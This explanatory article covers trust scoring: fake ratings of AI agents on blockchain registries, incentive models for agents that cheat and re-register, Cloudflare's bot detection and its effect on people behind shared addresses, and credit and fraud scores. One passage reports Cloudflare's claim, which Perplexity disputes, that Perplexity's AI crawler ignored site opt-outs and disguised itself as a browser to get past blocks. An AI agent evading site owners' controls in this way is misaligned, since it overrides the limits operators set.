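Some of the flagged behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder left 90 ratings for three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Because of the contract, the main funding test would have missed these wallets, and the study found them with a further check. But 80 wallets are under 3% of the reviewers on Base, so this case doesn't confirm that 90.6% of those reviewers were coordinated.

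Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. Most of these ratings were exactly 70, which would keep an agent below many thresholds. This looks more like an automatic grading program than paid praise. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the ratings flagged as coordinated lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base.

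The agents' owners may not have been involved in faking the ratings. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no description file. Promoting an agent that nobody can find or hire makes little sense, so someone was probably rating agents in bulk. On Ethereum, the ratings look more deliberate. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents with a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall.

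Some ratings that the test flagged cite real payments, so it may also have flagged real customers. On Base, only 770 ratings included proof of payment, and the test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. The study concludes that a claimed proof is no sign that a rating is genuine, because the registry doesn't check it. But 668 of the 770 cite payments that really went into the shared escrow account of one agent marketplace. Only 57 of the 770 weren't flagged, so more than 600 flagged ratings cite a real payment. Their raters may be real customers, or they may have paid their own agents or copied someone else's payment details. The marketplace pools its payments, so the study couldn't match them to the rated agents.

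The share of fake ratings is therefore less certain than the share of ratings that lack evidence. A cautious service that ignores every flagged rating would have no ratings left for 86.8% of the rated agents on Base, so an honest agent in that group would look like a newcomer.

### What the designers intended

The designers of ERC-8004 never meant the raw average rating to be a trust signal, and they left the scoring to others. An early version of Ethereum's specification predicted that Sybil attacks would inflate the reputations of fake agents. According to CryptoSlate, the current design assumes that people will buy reviews and collude. The researchers shared their findings with the Ethereum team and revised the paper after the team commented.

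This is a fair defence of the protocol, but it doesn't give a shop a reliable score today, because the shop must already know which raters to trust before it can filter the ratings. Ready-made scores don't necessarily solve this. Quicknode's formula has a "Sybil resistance" component that counts different clients. It limits the influence of one very active rater, such as the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times, but the 80 wallets run by one operator would presumably count as 80 clients.

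Ratings are much more expensive to fake when they depend on payments and on who made them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million, on 16 blockchains. It rates a seller by how payments connect the seller to a network the buyer already trusts. One of its methods treats the payments as pipes and calculates how much could flow from the buyer to the seller. Adding fake accounts at the far end of a narrow pipe doesn't increase how much can flow through it. *AgentValve* uses a similar limit when deciding whether to authorise payments.

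In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating ratings that depend on a seller's connection to the buyer's network cost 20% of everything those buyers spent. That made these ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than ratings based on what similar buyers chose. But a good new seller with no connection to the buyer's network would presumably get no useful rating.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* shows that scores are easy to move and that many ratings look coordinated, but it did not measure whether fake ratings caused any harm, such as leading someone to hire a bad agent or lose money. One reader of OB-David's analysis of the Ethereum ratings pointed out that public records may also be incomplete, because agents may coordinate and evaluate each other elsewhere and record only some of it on the blockchain.

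### Throwaway identities

Even accurate ratings may not keep an agent honest if its owner can abandon a badly rated name and register a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the risk of losing a reputation is enough to deter dishonesty.

In one model, an agent's average rating and the depth of its track record make up its reputation, which determines how much business clients entrust to it. In each period, the agent can work honestly, earn a fee and keep its reputation, or it can cheat. An agent that cheats takes part of the clients' money, but must then pay to re-enter the market and start again with almost no reputation.

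A good reputation therefore has two effects. It brings in future fees, which the agent loses by cheating, and it also puts more money within the agent's reach. Let f be the fee per dollar of business, θ the share of each dollar that the agent could steal, and β the value today of a dollar earned next period. If the agent's business stays constant, honest work is worth f + fβ + fβ² + …, which adds up to f / (1 − β) per dollar. When reputation changes slowly and there is no deposit to lose, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if:

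θ > f / (1 − β)

In the paper's baseline example, the agent earns a fee of 6% and could steal 70%. Suppose β is 0.9, the largest agents handle $1,000 per period, re-entry costs $50, and a newcomer handles $10 per period. These are the two choices for a small agent and a large one:

| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | $165 |
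| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |

The small agent does better by staying honest, but cheating becomes the better strategy at about $446 per period, which the large agent exceeds. In this example, a client is at greater risk from the agent with the better reputation, because that agent has built up enough business to make cheating worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on β, which measures how much the agent values future income. If β is 0.95, honest work is worth $1,200 to the large agent and cheating only about $660, so the agent does better by staying honest, as most people would expect. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often clients arrive, so an agent with frequent work has more reason to protect its reputation. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real market for agents.

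The model also leaves out fake ratings, which could make restarting much easier. If the large agent in the example could use them to win back all its business by the next period, it would make $650 per period by cheating every time, compared with $60 by working honestly. A service that relies on raw averages comes closest to allowing this.

Deposits can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose the large agent must put up 10% of the business it handles and loses the deposit if it cheats, and tying up the money costs it 3% of the deposit per period. Honest work is then worth $570 and cheating about $555. But deposits also make honest work less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by putting less effort into their service.

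Gatta and colleagues also compare an agent that must restart after cheating with one that keeps its name and receives a bad rating. The agent that keeps its name generally gains from cheating in more situations, because one bad rating does little harm to a long record. Restarting is the harsher penalty, but only because newcomers get so little business.

Penalizing newcomers also hurts honest ones, since a service can't tell them apart from cheats with a new name. But if the service treats newcomers generously, cheats can escape a bad score more easily by registering again. For example, the Beta formula gives an agent with one good outcome and five bad ones a score of 0.25, and its owner could double that to 0.5 by registering it again. Quicknode's starting score of 0 removes this advantage, but an honest new agent then starts with the same score as the worst agent in the registry.

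## Bot detection and the people it shuts out

Ratings of AI agents don't yet affect many people, but bot scores already help decide whether an ordinary visitor can open a page, log in or pay. Throwaway identities are a problem here too. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that someone a site has blocked can return as a stranger. A site that doesn't want to make everyone log in has to judge visitors by the traces they leave.

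### What a detector sees

A browser has to send an internet address (IP address) so that the site can reply. It usually also sets up an encrypted connection, which different software does in slightly different ways. Most browsers also send a line of text called the user agent, which names the browser and operating system. The server records when the request arrived and which data centre handled it. A script in the page can also record behaviour, such as how the visitor moves the pointer.

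This evidence is imprecise because the visitor controls the device that sends most of it. The more closely a site examines browsers to catch bots, the more easily it can use the same details to track people for advertising.

### From traces to a score

Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes several detection engines that contribute to a request's score from 1 to 99. One compares each request with a database of fingerprints left by known malicious software, and a confident match gets a score of 1. An optional engine learns what traffic normally looks like on a particular site and picks out requests that don't fit.

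Most scores from 2 to 99 come from a machine-learning model called Adaptive Intelligence. Cloudflare trains it on details of past requests, such as headers and browser signals, to estimate the probability that a human sent a new request. Cloudflare then converts that probability into a score. It also uses a cookie to take account of a visitor's other requests, so one odd request is less likely to make a person look like a bot.

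Cloudflare used to release new models months or years apart, but it retrains this one more often. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, large customers get it if they turn on automatic updates, while the others keep a fixed version. Two sites could therefore score the same visitor differently on the same day. An update could also lower a visitor's score from 32 to 28, below a site's threshold of 30, even though neither the visitor nor the site had changed anything. Cloudflare advises site owners to review their rules periodically for this reason.

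A site owner can set a rule that blocks visitors with low scores or gives them a challenge, a test that the visitor or the visitor's browser has to pass. Cloudflare says it serves 7.6 billion challenges a day. An owner can also set a rate limit, which restricts how many requests the site accepts from one source in a given time and doesn't have to use the bot score.

### Watching the whole session

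A challenge tests a visitor at one moment. On July 13, 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out a system that keeps checking for as long as the visitor stays on the site (*Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). A script records pointer movements, typing rhythm (but not which keys the visitor presses), and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's software then checks whether these signals are consistent with one another and resemble human behaviour.

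The evidence builds up during the session, and neither a bot nor a person the system misjudges can erase it by reloading the page. Cloudflare says it doesn't link the signals to user accounts or show them to site owners. This is good for privacy, but it means an owner who receives a complaint can't look up which movements counted against the customer.

Site owners choose how much Precursor can do. Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes a "Monitor" mode, which collects signals without acting on them, and an "Armed" mode, which can change the bot score and withdraw the clearance a visitor earned by passing an earlier challenge. If Ana browses a shop herself and then lets her agent take over her browser at the checkout, a site in Armed mode may challenge her again.

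Sites that switch to Armed mode without having used Cloudflare's older detection script may see more traffic scoring below 30. Some of that traffic will come from bots the sites used to miss, but Cloudflare doesn't estimate how much will come from people.

Lee and Elmore counted 206 million Precursor evaluations on 73,438 sites over 24 hours in the summer of 2026. They report that suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a session, where a single test would miss it. Their figures show that Precursor is widely used, but do not measure how often it mistakes a person for a bot.

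### One address, many people

Many security rules assume that an internet address belongs to one household or device, which was never guaranteed and is now often wrong. IPv4, the older and still common address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries that hand them out had run low by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by putting many customers behind one address, a practice called carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT). Hundreds or thousands of people can share an address this way, usually without knowing it.

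In October 2025, two Cloudflare researchers, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, reported on how websites treat these people. They first had to find the shared addresses, since nothing in a web request reveals them. They collected examples in several ways:

- They used more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world to trace the route from a customer's connection to its public address. An extra layer of address translation along the way is a strong sign of CGNAT.
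- They searched public records of address names for terms such as "cgnat", which some providers include, and checked that those providers really use the technology.
- They subscribed to VPN services, which send a customer's traffic through the service's own computers, and noted the addresses they received.

This gave Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 belonging to VPNs and similar services, and 878,560 that weren't shared on a large scale, according to slides on the same study, *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*.

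They then used a 1% sample of Cloudflare's request logs to train a model to tell the groups apart. The model relied mainly on the diversity of the traffic. A thousand households use many different browsers and visit many unrelated sites, whereas a single busy server may send just as many requests, all alike. The model also used data on neighbouring addresses, because providers tend to use CGNAT on whole blocks while VPN addresses are more scattered.

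The researchers trained the model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, keeping neighbouring addresses in the same portion so that the model couldn't score well just by recognising a block it had already seen. It was right 98% of the time, whereas always answering "not shared" would have been right about 69% of the time on the full set of examples. It also reached 96% accuracy on separate data, including some from a mobile provider. It may do worse on networks unlike those in the examples, and the researchers accept that its quality depends on how reliable those examples are.

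#### Similar scores, different treatment

Giotsas and Fayed then compared how often Cloudflare's bot score labelled requests as automated:

| | CGNAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of requests labelled as bots | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean share of requests labelled as bots | 7% | 13.1% |
| Relative frequency of rate limiting | 3 | 1 |

The medians are almost the same, but the means differ because some unshared addresses send only automated traffic. If nine homes each had a bot rate of 4% and one server had a rate of 100%, the median would be 4% and the mean 13.6%. Shared addresses rarely reach such extremes because they mix many people's traffic. Most had bot rates below 15%.

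Bot scores therefore don't seem to explain why websites rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as unshared ones. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely reason is the rules that site owners set, which catch legitimate traffic when many people use one address. The slides report that CGNAT addresses send proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. This supports their explanation, because a rule that counts requests per address will catch CGNAT addresses sooner, whatever their bot scores.

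This is still an inference, because the researchers don't report which rules stopped which requests. Cloudflare also sells the bot score, so a finding that its customers' rules are at fault suits the company. And equal bot rates don't prove equal accuracy. If shared addresses really carry less automated traffic than the average home connection, a rate of 4.8% could include more mislabelled humans. Settling that would require checking which visitors were human. The comparison also predates Precursor and Adaptive Intelligence, so it doesn't show whether the newer systems treat shared addresses equally well.

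#### A limit that 200 shoppers exceed together

Suppose an online shop accepts up to 100 requests a minute from each IP address. An ordinary shopper makes two requests a minute, but 200 shoppers sharing an address make 400, so the shop refuses three out of every four requests. If the rule blocks the address for ten minutes after a breach, all 200 lose access for that time. A program copying the shop's prices from its own address can make 90 requests a minute and stay under the limit.

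The shop could raise the limit for addresses it knows many people share. *Moving past bots vs. humans* gives the example of a site that allows a shared address ten times as many requests as a single user. That would give the 200 shoppers 1,000 requests a minute, 600 more than they need, and one abusive program behind the same address could use the surplus. Counting requests per browser session would separate the shoppers better, although a program could get around it by repeatedly opening new sessions.

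Regulators and the people who write internet standards have known about this problem for years. Giotsas and Fayed quote a 2015 report by Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator, which warned that blocking one shared address could affect a provider's entire customer base. Cloudflare says it is now using its detector to improve its own products and working with customers on their rules.

### Why Africa and parts of Asia are most exposed

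Registries gave out the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, mainly to organisations in North America and Europe. Countries where most people came online later had fewer addresses left to divide among more users. Many of those users connect through mobile networks, where CGNAT is common. Giotsas and Fayed found that CGNAT addresses make up the largest share of all addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African networks also had far more distinct browsers behind each shared address, which suggests that more people share it. A per-address limit that rarely affects a household in Canada could therefore block people in Africa often.

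In absolute numbers, the most CGNAT addresses are in Brazil, India and the United States, so the problem isn't confined to poorer countries.

A second study, *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, complicates the explanation. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, again including Fayed, examined a sample of Cloudflare's traffic from February 26, 2025, after filtering out bots. The sample covered about 196 million addresses in 198 countries. Worldwide, 5% of addresses sent 55% of requests, while in Zimbabwe 5% sent 83%. Four of the five countries where traffic was most concentrated in a small share of addresses were in sub-Saharan Africa.

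A shortage of addresses did not explain these differences well. Addresses per person correlated only weakly with concentration (0.19 for requests and −0.15 for browsers). The share of mobile devices had no significant correlation with it, and the dominance of one provider didn't explain it either. Syria and Cuba each send almost all their requests through a single provider, yet their traffic was among the most evenly spread. Habib and colleagues suspect that much depends on how individual providers choose to run their networks.

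This doesn't refute the first study, because concentration and sharing are different things. If every address in a country served 50 people, the country's concentration score would be about 0, even though everyone would be sharing an address. The two studies agree that providers' decisions matter, since Giotsas and Fayed found many networks that use CGNAT despite having more addresses than users. Customers have no say in these decisions and can't easily tell whether they are affected.

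IPv6, a newer kind of address, is plentiful enough to end the shortage, but it wouldn't reliably identify people. Devices regularly change their IPv6 addresses for privacy, as Habib and colleagues note, and VPN users would still share addresses.

### VPNs, privacy tools, screen readers and old devices

People who use a VPN often share addresses by choice, and defenders are less inclined to make allowances for them. The slides by Giotsas and colleagues describe VPNs and proxies as "often abused for malicious purposes", but argue that websites shouldn't punish people for CGNAT, because they didn't choose it. But many companies send their employees' traffic through a shared proxy. *Moving past bots vs. humans* acknowledges that websites block such traffic and that some people don't know their connection uses a proxy. The study's figures on rate limiting don't show VPN users separately.

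Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers, creates a similar problem. Many users share a limited number of exit points to the web, so one abusive user can damage an address's reputation for everyone else who uses it.

Some of the evidence that bot detection causes trouble for people is old and anecdotal. Habib and colleagues cite two people's complaints on Cloudflare's forum from 2018 and 2019, including one from a home user who had to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for bots) on almost every site they visited. Two complaints don't show how common the problem was, and the checks have changed since. Cloudflare has replaced the puzzles with Turnstile, which makes the test easier or harder depending on the estimated risk. Since 2019 it has also accepted anonymous credentials, which let visitors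 prove they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are. Early discussion of these credentials focused on Tor users, but today they mainly serve people on privacy relays, such as Apple's Private Relay.

Privacy settings can still make access harder. Precursor runs through a script and stores a visitor's clearance in a cookie, so someone whose browser deletes cookies after each visit will probably need to get clearance again next time. If a site shows a check page to every visitor without a verified session, that person would see it each time they return.

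Behavioural checks raise a different problem for people with disabilities. Blind people who use screen readers, which read the page aloud, often navigate with the keyboard and may hardly move the pointer. One of Precursor's checks is whether typing happens only while a text field is active, but keyboard users also press keys to jump between headings and links. Cloudflare may well allow for this, but its launch post doesn't mention screen readers or give an error rate for the people who use them.

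Cloudflare has redesigned its challenge page to meet AAA, the strictest level of the main accessibility standard for websites. The redesign should help disabled visitors complete challenges, but it doesn't affect how often the system challenges them.

Device checks could exclude people completely. With device attestation, a phone or computer provides cryptographic proof, usually backed by its manufacturer, that it is a genuine and approved model. *Moving past bots vs. humans* warns that accepting only attested devices would shut out people with older ones, and that requiring an Apple or Google account would shut out users of less common systems. It presents these as dangers to avoid and doesn't count how many people such rules already affect. Its proposed test is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still use the web.

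### How software earns admission

Websites need to tell bots apart because blocking them all would also block the search crawlers that help people find a site. The user agent is poor evidence of a bot's identity because any program can copy another's. IP addresses are also unreliable because they are sometimes reassigned.

Web Bot Auth solves this with signatures. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) describes how it works:

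1. The bot's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. The operator registers the public key's location with Cloudflare.
3. The bot signs each request with the secret key and includes an expiry time, so that nobody can copy the request and reuse it later.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature against the public key before the request reaches the site.

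If the signature check fails, Cloudflare falls back on its usual detection methods, so an unsigned bot isn't necessarily shut out. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms. Bots on Cloudflare's verified list don't have to pass challenges meant to detect automation, because they have declared that they are automated.

A signature proves who operates a bot, but not that the bot behaves well. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* therefore requires bots to identify themselves honestly and avoid abuse, for example by keeping to a reasonable number of requests and obeying robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages it doesn't want bots to visit. Cloudflare can remove a bot for breaking these rules. It can also remove one whose operator meant no harm, if an attacker took over the bot's addresses or the operator left a security hole open.

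Sites using Cloudflare once let all verified bots through automatically, but The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that access now depends on what a bot does. A site might admit a search crawler but block one that gathers training data for AI models, even if both state their purpose honestly.

Small operators may struggle to get on the list. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several sites, which would have ruled out an agent one person built for their own shopping. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises the program as centralised and says Cloudflare removes bots whose traffic goes quiet. It accepts that this is useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the web as a whole.

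Cloudflare has made some changes that could help. It has proposed a common format for lists of signing bots, which would let other organisations run their own (PPC Land, *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*). Since August 2026, operators have also been able to edit their applications and track their progress (Cloudflare, *BotBase for Operators*, 2026). There is no comparable list for a person who shares an IP address with 200 other people to apply to.

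#### Perplexity and the trust bands

The best-known removal came in August 2025, when Cloudflare took the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, off its verified list and added rules to help sites block it. Cloudflare said the crawler had tried to reach sites that had opted out, and that when sites blocked it, Perplexity switched to a user agent that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac.

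Perplexity disputed this. It denied training AI models on the pages and said its software was more like an assistant than a crawler because it fetched them to answer users' questions. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it. Signatures would only partly settle such a dispute, because they can prove that a request came from Perplexity, but an unsigned request could still come from Perplexity or anyone else.

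Cloudflare plans to grade verified bots continuously, which would give it an option between keeping a bot on the list and removing it. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published by Cloudflare on October 16, outlines a system that monitors whether each bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down when a site replies that it is sending too many requests. The system would give each bot a "trust band", a range that shows how consistently it respects site owners' wishes, and would report the behaviour behind the assessment. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that the monitoring already runs inside Cloudflare. The company intends to publish the bands and later let site owners choose the lowest band they will accept, but it gave no date, and there was no sign of a launch by early December.

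The bands would reward bots for following a site owner's wishes, which may differ from those of the bot's user. For example, a site might use robots.txt to keep shopping agents away from its prices. An agent that compared those prices anyway because its user had asked would risk a lower band. Site owners are already getting more say over such agents. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published in November, introduced tools that let them see personal agents and manage their access.

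## Credit and fraud scores that refuse people automatically

A good bot score gets Ana to the checkout, where two other kinds of score help decide whether she can buy the washing machine. A credit score estimates whether a person will repay a loan. A fraud score estimates whether a request, such as a payment or an application, is genuine. Neither kind of score is new. According to *AI and Central Banking* (Barr, 2025), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, noted the use of AI in consumer lending as early as 1997. In April 2025, a Federal Reserve speech called traditional forms of AI essential in areas like fraud detection.

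### Ana's loan application

Suppose Ana applies to pay for the $600 machine in instalments. In the United States, a typical application goes like this:

1. Ana gives the lender her name, address, income and employer.
2. The lender's software sends her identifying details to a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on borrowers.
3. The bureau finds her file, which contains what other lenders have reported about her: accounts, balances, late payments and defaults.
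4. The bureau runs a formula on the file, often one designed by another company such as FICO, and returns a score with codes for whatever lowered it most.
5. The lender may also ask a fraud-prevention company whether her name, address and phone number belong together.
6. The lender's software combines the results with her income and compares them with its threshold.

At least four companies take part (the shop, the lender, the bureau and the designer of the formula), as well as every lender that has reported on Ana. Only the lender sets the threshold, so the bureau can say it didn't refuse anyone. The EU's highest court weakened that defence in 2023. In a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

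The formula comes from past loans whose outcomes are known. A statistical model finds which details in the borrowers' files went with repayment and gives each one a weight. In the classic method, logistic regression, the weighted details add up to the logarithm of the odds of repayment, which the designer then converts to a convenient scale:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repayment)

Designers often choose B so that the odds of repayment double every 20 points. Suppose a score of 640 means that 15 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. Then 660 means 30 to 1, and 620 means 7.5 to 1. The chance of default is about 12% at 620, 6% at 640 and 3% at 660.

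The lender can calculate its threshold from these odds, as a shop can from the risk of fraud. If it earns $30 when Ana repays and loses $400 when she defaults, it breaks even at odds of about 13.3 to 1, which correspond to a score of about 637. It would refuse an applicant who scores 636, although about 93 in 100 such applicants would repay.

All of this assumes that the credit file is right. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 people checked their files at the three main US bureaus with expert help and disputed the mistakes they found. One in five had an error that a bureau then corrected. Scores changed for 13% of the participants, and about 5% had errors that could have made them pay more for a loan. For roughly one person in 250, a score changed by more than 100 points. On the scale above, 100 points changes the odds of repayment by a factor of 32. Today's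 error rates may be different, but few studies have checked files with the people they describe.

### Ana's card payment

If Ana pays by card, the shop's website sends her card number, the amount, her delivery address and details of her device to a payment processor. A processor such as Stripe may block the payment if its risk score is too high. Otherwise the payment goes through the shop's bank to a card network such as Visa, which can add its own risk score, and then to the bank that issued Ana's card. That bank checks whether she has enough money or credit and runs its own fraud model, using a spending history that the shop never sees. The answer usually comes back within a few seconds.

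Five companies can therefore handle one payment, and three of them may score it. The shop or its processor sets one threshold and the card issuer sets another. If the issuer refuses, it sends back a short code, and a common one, "do not honor", gives no reason. The shop's website then shows a message that the card was declined. If Stripe blocked the payment before it reached the network, Ana's bank may have no record of it, so calling the bank won't help her.

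The two kinds of score work differently:

| | Credit score | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this person repay? | Is this request genuine? |
| Main data | Years of borrowing and repayment | The request itself, the device, recent activity, known frauds |
| Time available | Seconds to days | Often under a second |
| How long it matters | Months or years | One request, unless someone records the suspicion |
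| What a refused person hears | In the US, the main reasons | Often only that the payment failed |

A good credit score is weak evidence of a good fraud score, and vice versa. A thief who applies for a loan with a careful borrower's identity will get that borrower's excellent credit score, so lenders also check for fraud.

The difference in explanations is partly legal. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, notes that lenders must give refused applicants accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision. Companies also have a good reason to say little about fraud checks, because an explanation could show a thief what to change next time, but this means honest customers get no explanation either.

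### Eleven honest payments for each fraud

A fraud detector can be right almost all the time and still be wrong about most of the payments it flags. Take a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

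The detector flags 10,890 payments, and only 900 of them are fraudulent. That is about 11 honest payments for each fraud. In terms of probability:

P(fraud, given a flag) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among honest payments can produce more flags than all the fraud does. The detector classifies 99% of the million payments correctly, which is less than the 99.9% it would get right by never flagging anything.

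The same detector's flags are correct much more often where fraud is common. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, it would flag 9,000 frauds and 9,900 honest payments, or about one fraud for each honest payment. At 10%, it would flag ten frauds for each honest payment. A shop therefore can't use an error rate measured on one kind of traffic to predict how many of its own refusals will be mistakes unless it also knows how common fraud is among its customers.

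### Moving the threshold

The usual way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold, so that the service refuses only the most suspicious payments. This also lets more fraud through. Suppose the detector performs as follows at four thresholds, and that every payment is for $100. The last two columns show the gain or loss, compared with having no detector, for a shop that pays $80 for each item and for one that pays $95:

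| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused | Shop paying $80 | Shop paying $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 500 | +$30,000 | +$45,000 |
| High | 700 | 1,998 | +$16,000 | +$57,000 |
| Medium | 900 | 9,990 | −$128,000 | +$36,000 |
| Low | 950 | 29,970 | −$523,000 | −$60,000 |

The detector in the previous example uses the medium threshold. It refuses an average of 11 honest payments for each fraud it stops, but the ratio is much worse for the frauds that the high threshold would miss. Going from the high threshold to the medium one stops 200 more frauds but refuses 7,992 more honest payments, or about 40 for each extra fraud. Going from medium to low refuses about 400 honest payments for each extra fraud.

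The shop paying $80 does best with the very high threshold. The shop paying $95 loses so little by turning away an honest buyer that it does best with the high threshold, even though that refuses four times as many of them.

These sums leave out the harm a refusal does to the buyer. Ana can wait a few days for a washing machine, but someone whose card fails at a pharmacy or while buying the last train ticket home may lose far more than the shop does. Missed fraud also harms honest people. At the very high threshold, 500 frauds get through, and in many of those cases a cardholder has to notice the payment, report it and wait for a refund.

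An extra check is often better than a refusal. If the bank asks every buyer with a flagged payment to confirm it in an app, and 95% of the honest ones do, the medium threshold stops about 500 honest payments instead of 9,990. The remaining 5% will include people with a new phone or no signal. They may also include people like Ana, if her agent tries to buy something while she is asleep and she misses the bank's request.

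### When one company's suspicion follows a person

A declined payment may be over in a minute, but the consequences last longer if a company records its suspicion where other companies can see it.

Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs the National Fraud Database. When a member, such as a bank or a car-finance company, suspects someone of fraud, it can file a marker under that person's name. Other members see the marker when they check the person, for example after a loan application. It can stay on the database for six years. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record and 6% more than the year before, and prevented £2.4 billion in fraud losses.

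That is about £5,400 per case, a large benefit if the figure is right. But it comes from the organisation that runs the database, and it has to be an estimate because prevented losses can't be observed. If members count every application they stopped, the total also includes applications from honest people.

Many of the people in the database are victims. Of more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, 59% were identity fraud, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Members who see a victim's marker are supposed to check that the applicant is really that person. But these markers can be wrong. In *DRN-5989298*, a case at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial companies, TSB had recorded a man as a victim of impersonation after receiving an account application in his name.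 He first told the bank he had never applied, but later confirmed that he had. The fraud had apparently never taken place, and he believed the marker was making it harder for him to open an account.

A Cifas marker requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, a lower standard than the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt, as the ombudsman explained in *DRN-6276539*, about a mortgage application with an altered bank statement. *DRN-6276164* says that under the Cifas test, companies must have evidence and facts but don't have to make judgements on each individual customer. A bank can't hold a trial before it warns others about a likely fraud, and a rule based on evidence is fairer than one based on whether an employee likes the customer. But the rule makes little allowance for someone who sent a false document because a scammer supplied it.

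People often discover a marker only when something else goes wrong:

- One man learned that Volkswagen's finance company had reported him for application fraud after his own bank told him it would close his account (*DRN-6096637*). He denied making the application.
- Another ran into unexpected delays when he applied for credit, and then found a marker that Halifax had filed about a mortgage it had already paid out (*DRN-6094969*).
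- A third found out through checks when he changed jobs, and said that companies had also declined his account applications (*DRN-5713458*).
- A fourth discovered his marker when he applied for a new bank account. He said that he was the victim of a scam and could no longer maintain essential business banking (*DRN-5854936*).

These are the customers' accounts, and the companies often defended their markers. In the Halifax and job-change cases, the ombudsman's investigators recommended rejecting the complaints. But some markers are wrong. In *DRN-5946650*, Rippengale ordered Santander to remove one that had caused a man trouble with his remortgage, and to pay him £200 for the distress and inconvenience.

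Complaints can't show how often markers are wrong, because many people never complain and those who do may have unusually strong or weak cases. About 90,000 of the cases filed in the first half of 2026 were not identity fraud. Even if only 1% of those were mistakes, about 900 markers would be wrong.

Cifas tells its members not to refuse anyone because of a marker alone, and to look into the case first. The complaints don't show how carefully members do this. A bank with plenty of other applicants has little reason to spend an hour investigating one with a marker, especially if accepting a fraudster could cost it thousands of pounds.

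The United States has similar databases for bank accounts. ChexSystems collects reports from banks about accounts they closed, for example because of suspected fraud or an unpaid overdraft, and generally keeps them for five years. Early Warning Services, which several of the largest US banks own, also supplies information that banks use to screen new customers. Someone who loses an account after a false alarm can therefore have trouble opening another elsewhere, and without an account it is hard to receive wages or pay rent.

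### Neutral data and protected traits

Some scores are unfair even when every record is accurate. Lending laws forbid lenders to treat people worse because of protected traits such as race, sex or religion. A lender can leave these traits out of its model and still use a proxy, which is something closely connected to them. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used to assess borrowers can be proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

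Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups. In the past two years, 200 applicants in the first group changed jobs, as did 400 in the second, because employers mostly offer the second group short-term work. In both groups, 90% of those who changed jobs would repay, compared with 95% of everyone else. If the lender approves only applicants with at least a 93% chance of repaying, it will refuse everyone who changed jobs. These include 180 people in the first group and 360 in the second who would have repaid, even though the lender never looked at anyone's ethnicity.

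Proxies are difficult to deal with when they predict default, as job changes do in this example. If the lender ignored job changes, it would lose money on some loans and might raise its prices for everyone. It would do better to find information that separates the 90% who would repay from the 10% who wouldn't, such as how much money they usually have left in their accounts at the end of the month. Whether the original rule is defensible depends a lot on whether such information exists and whether the lender looked for it.

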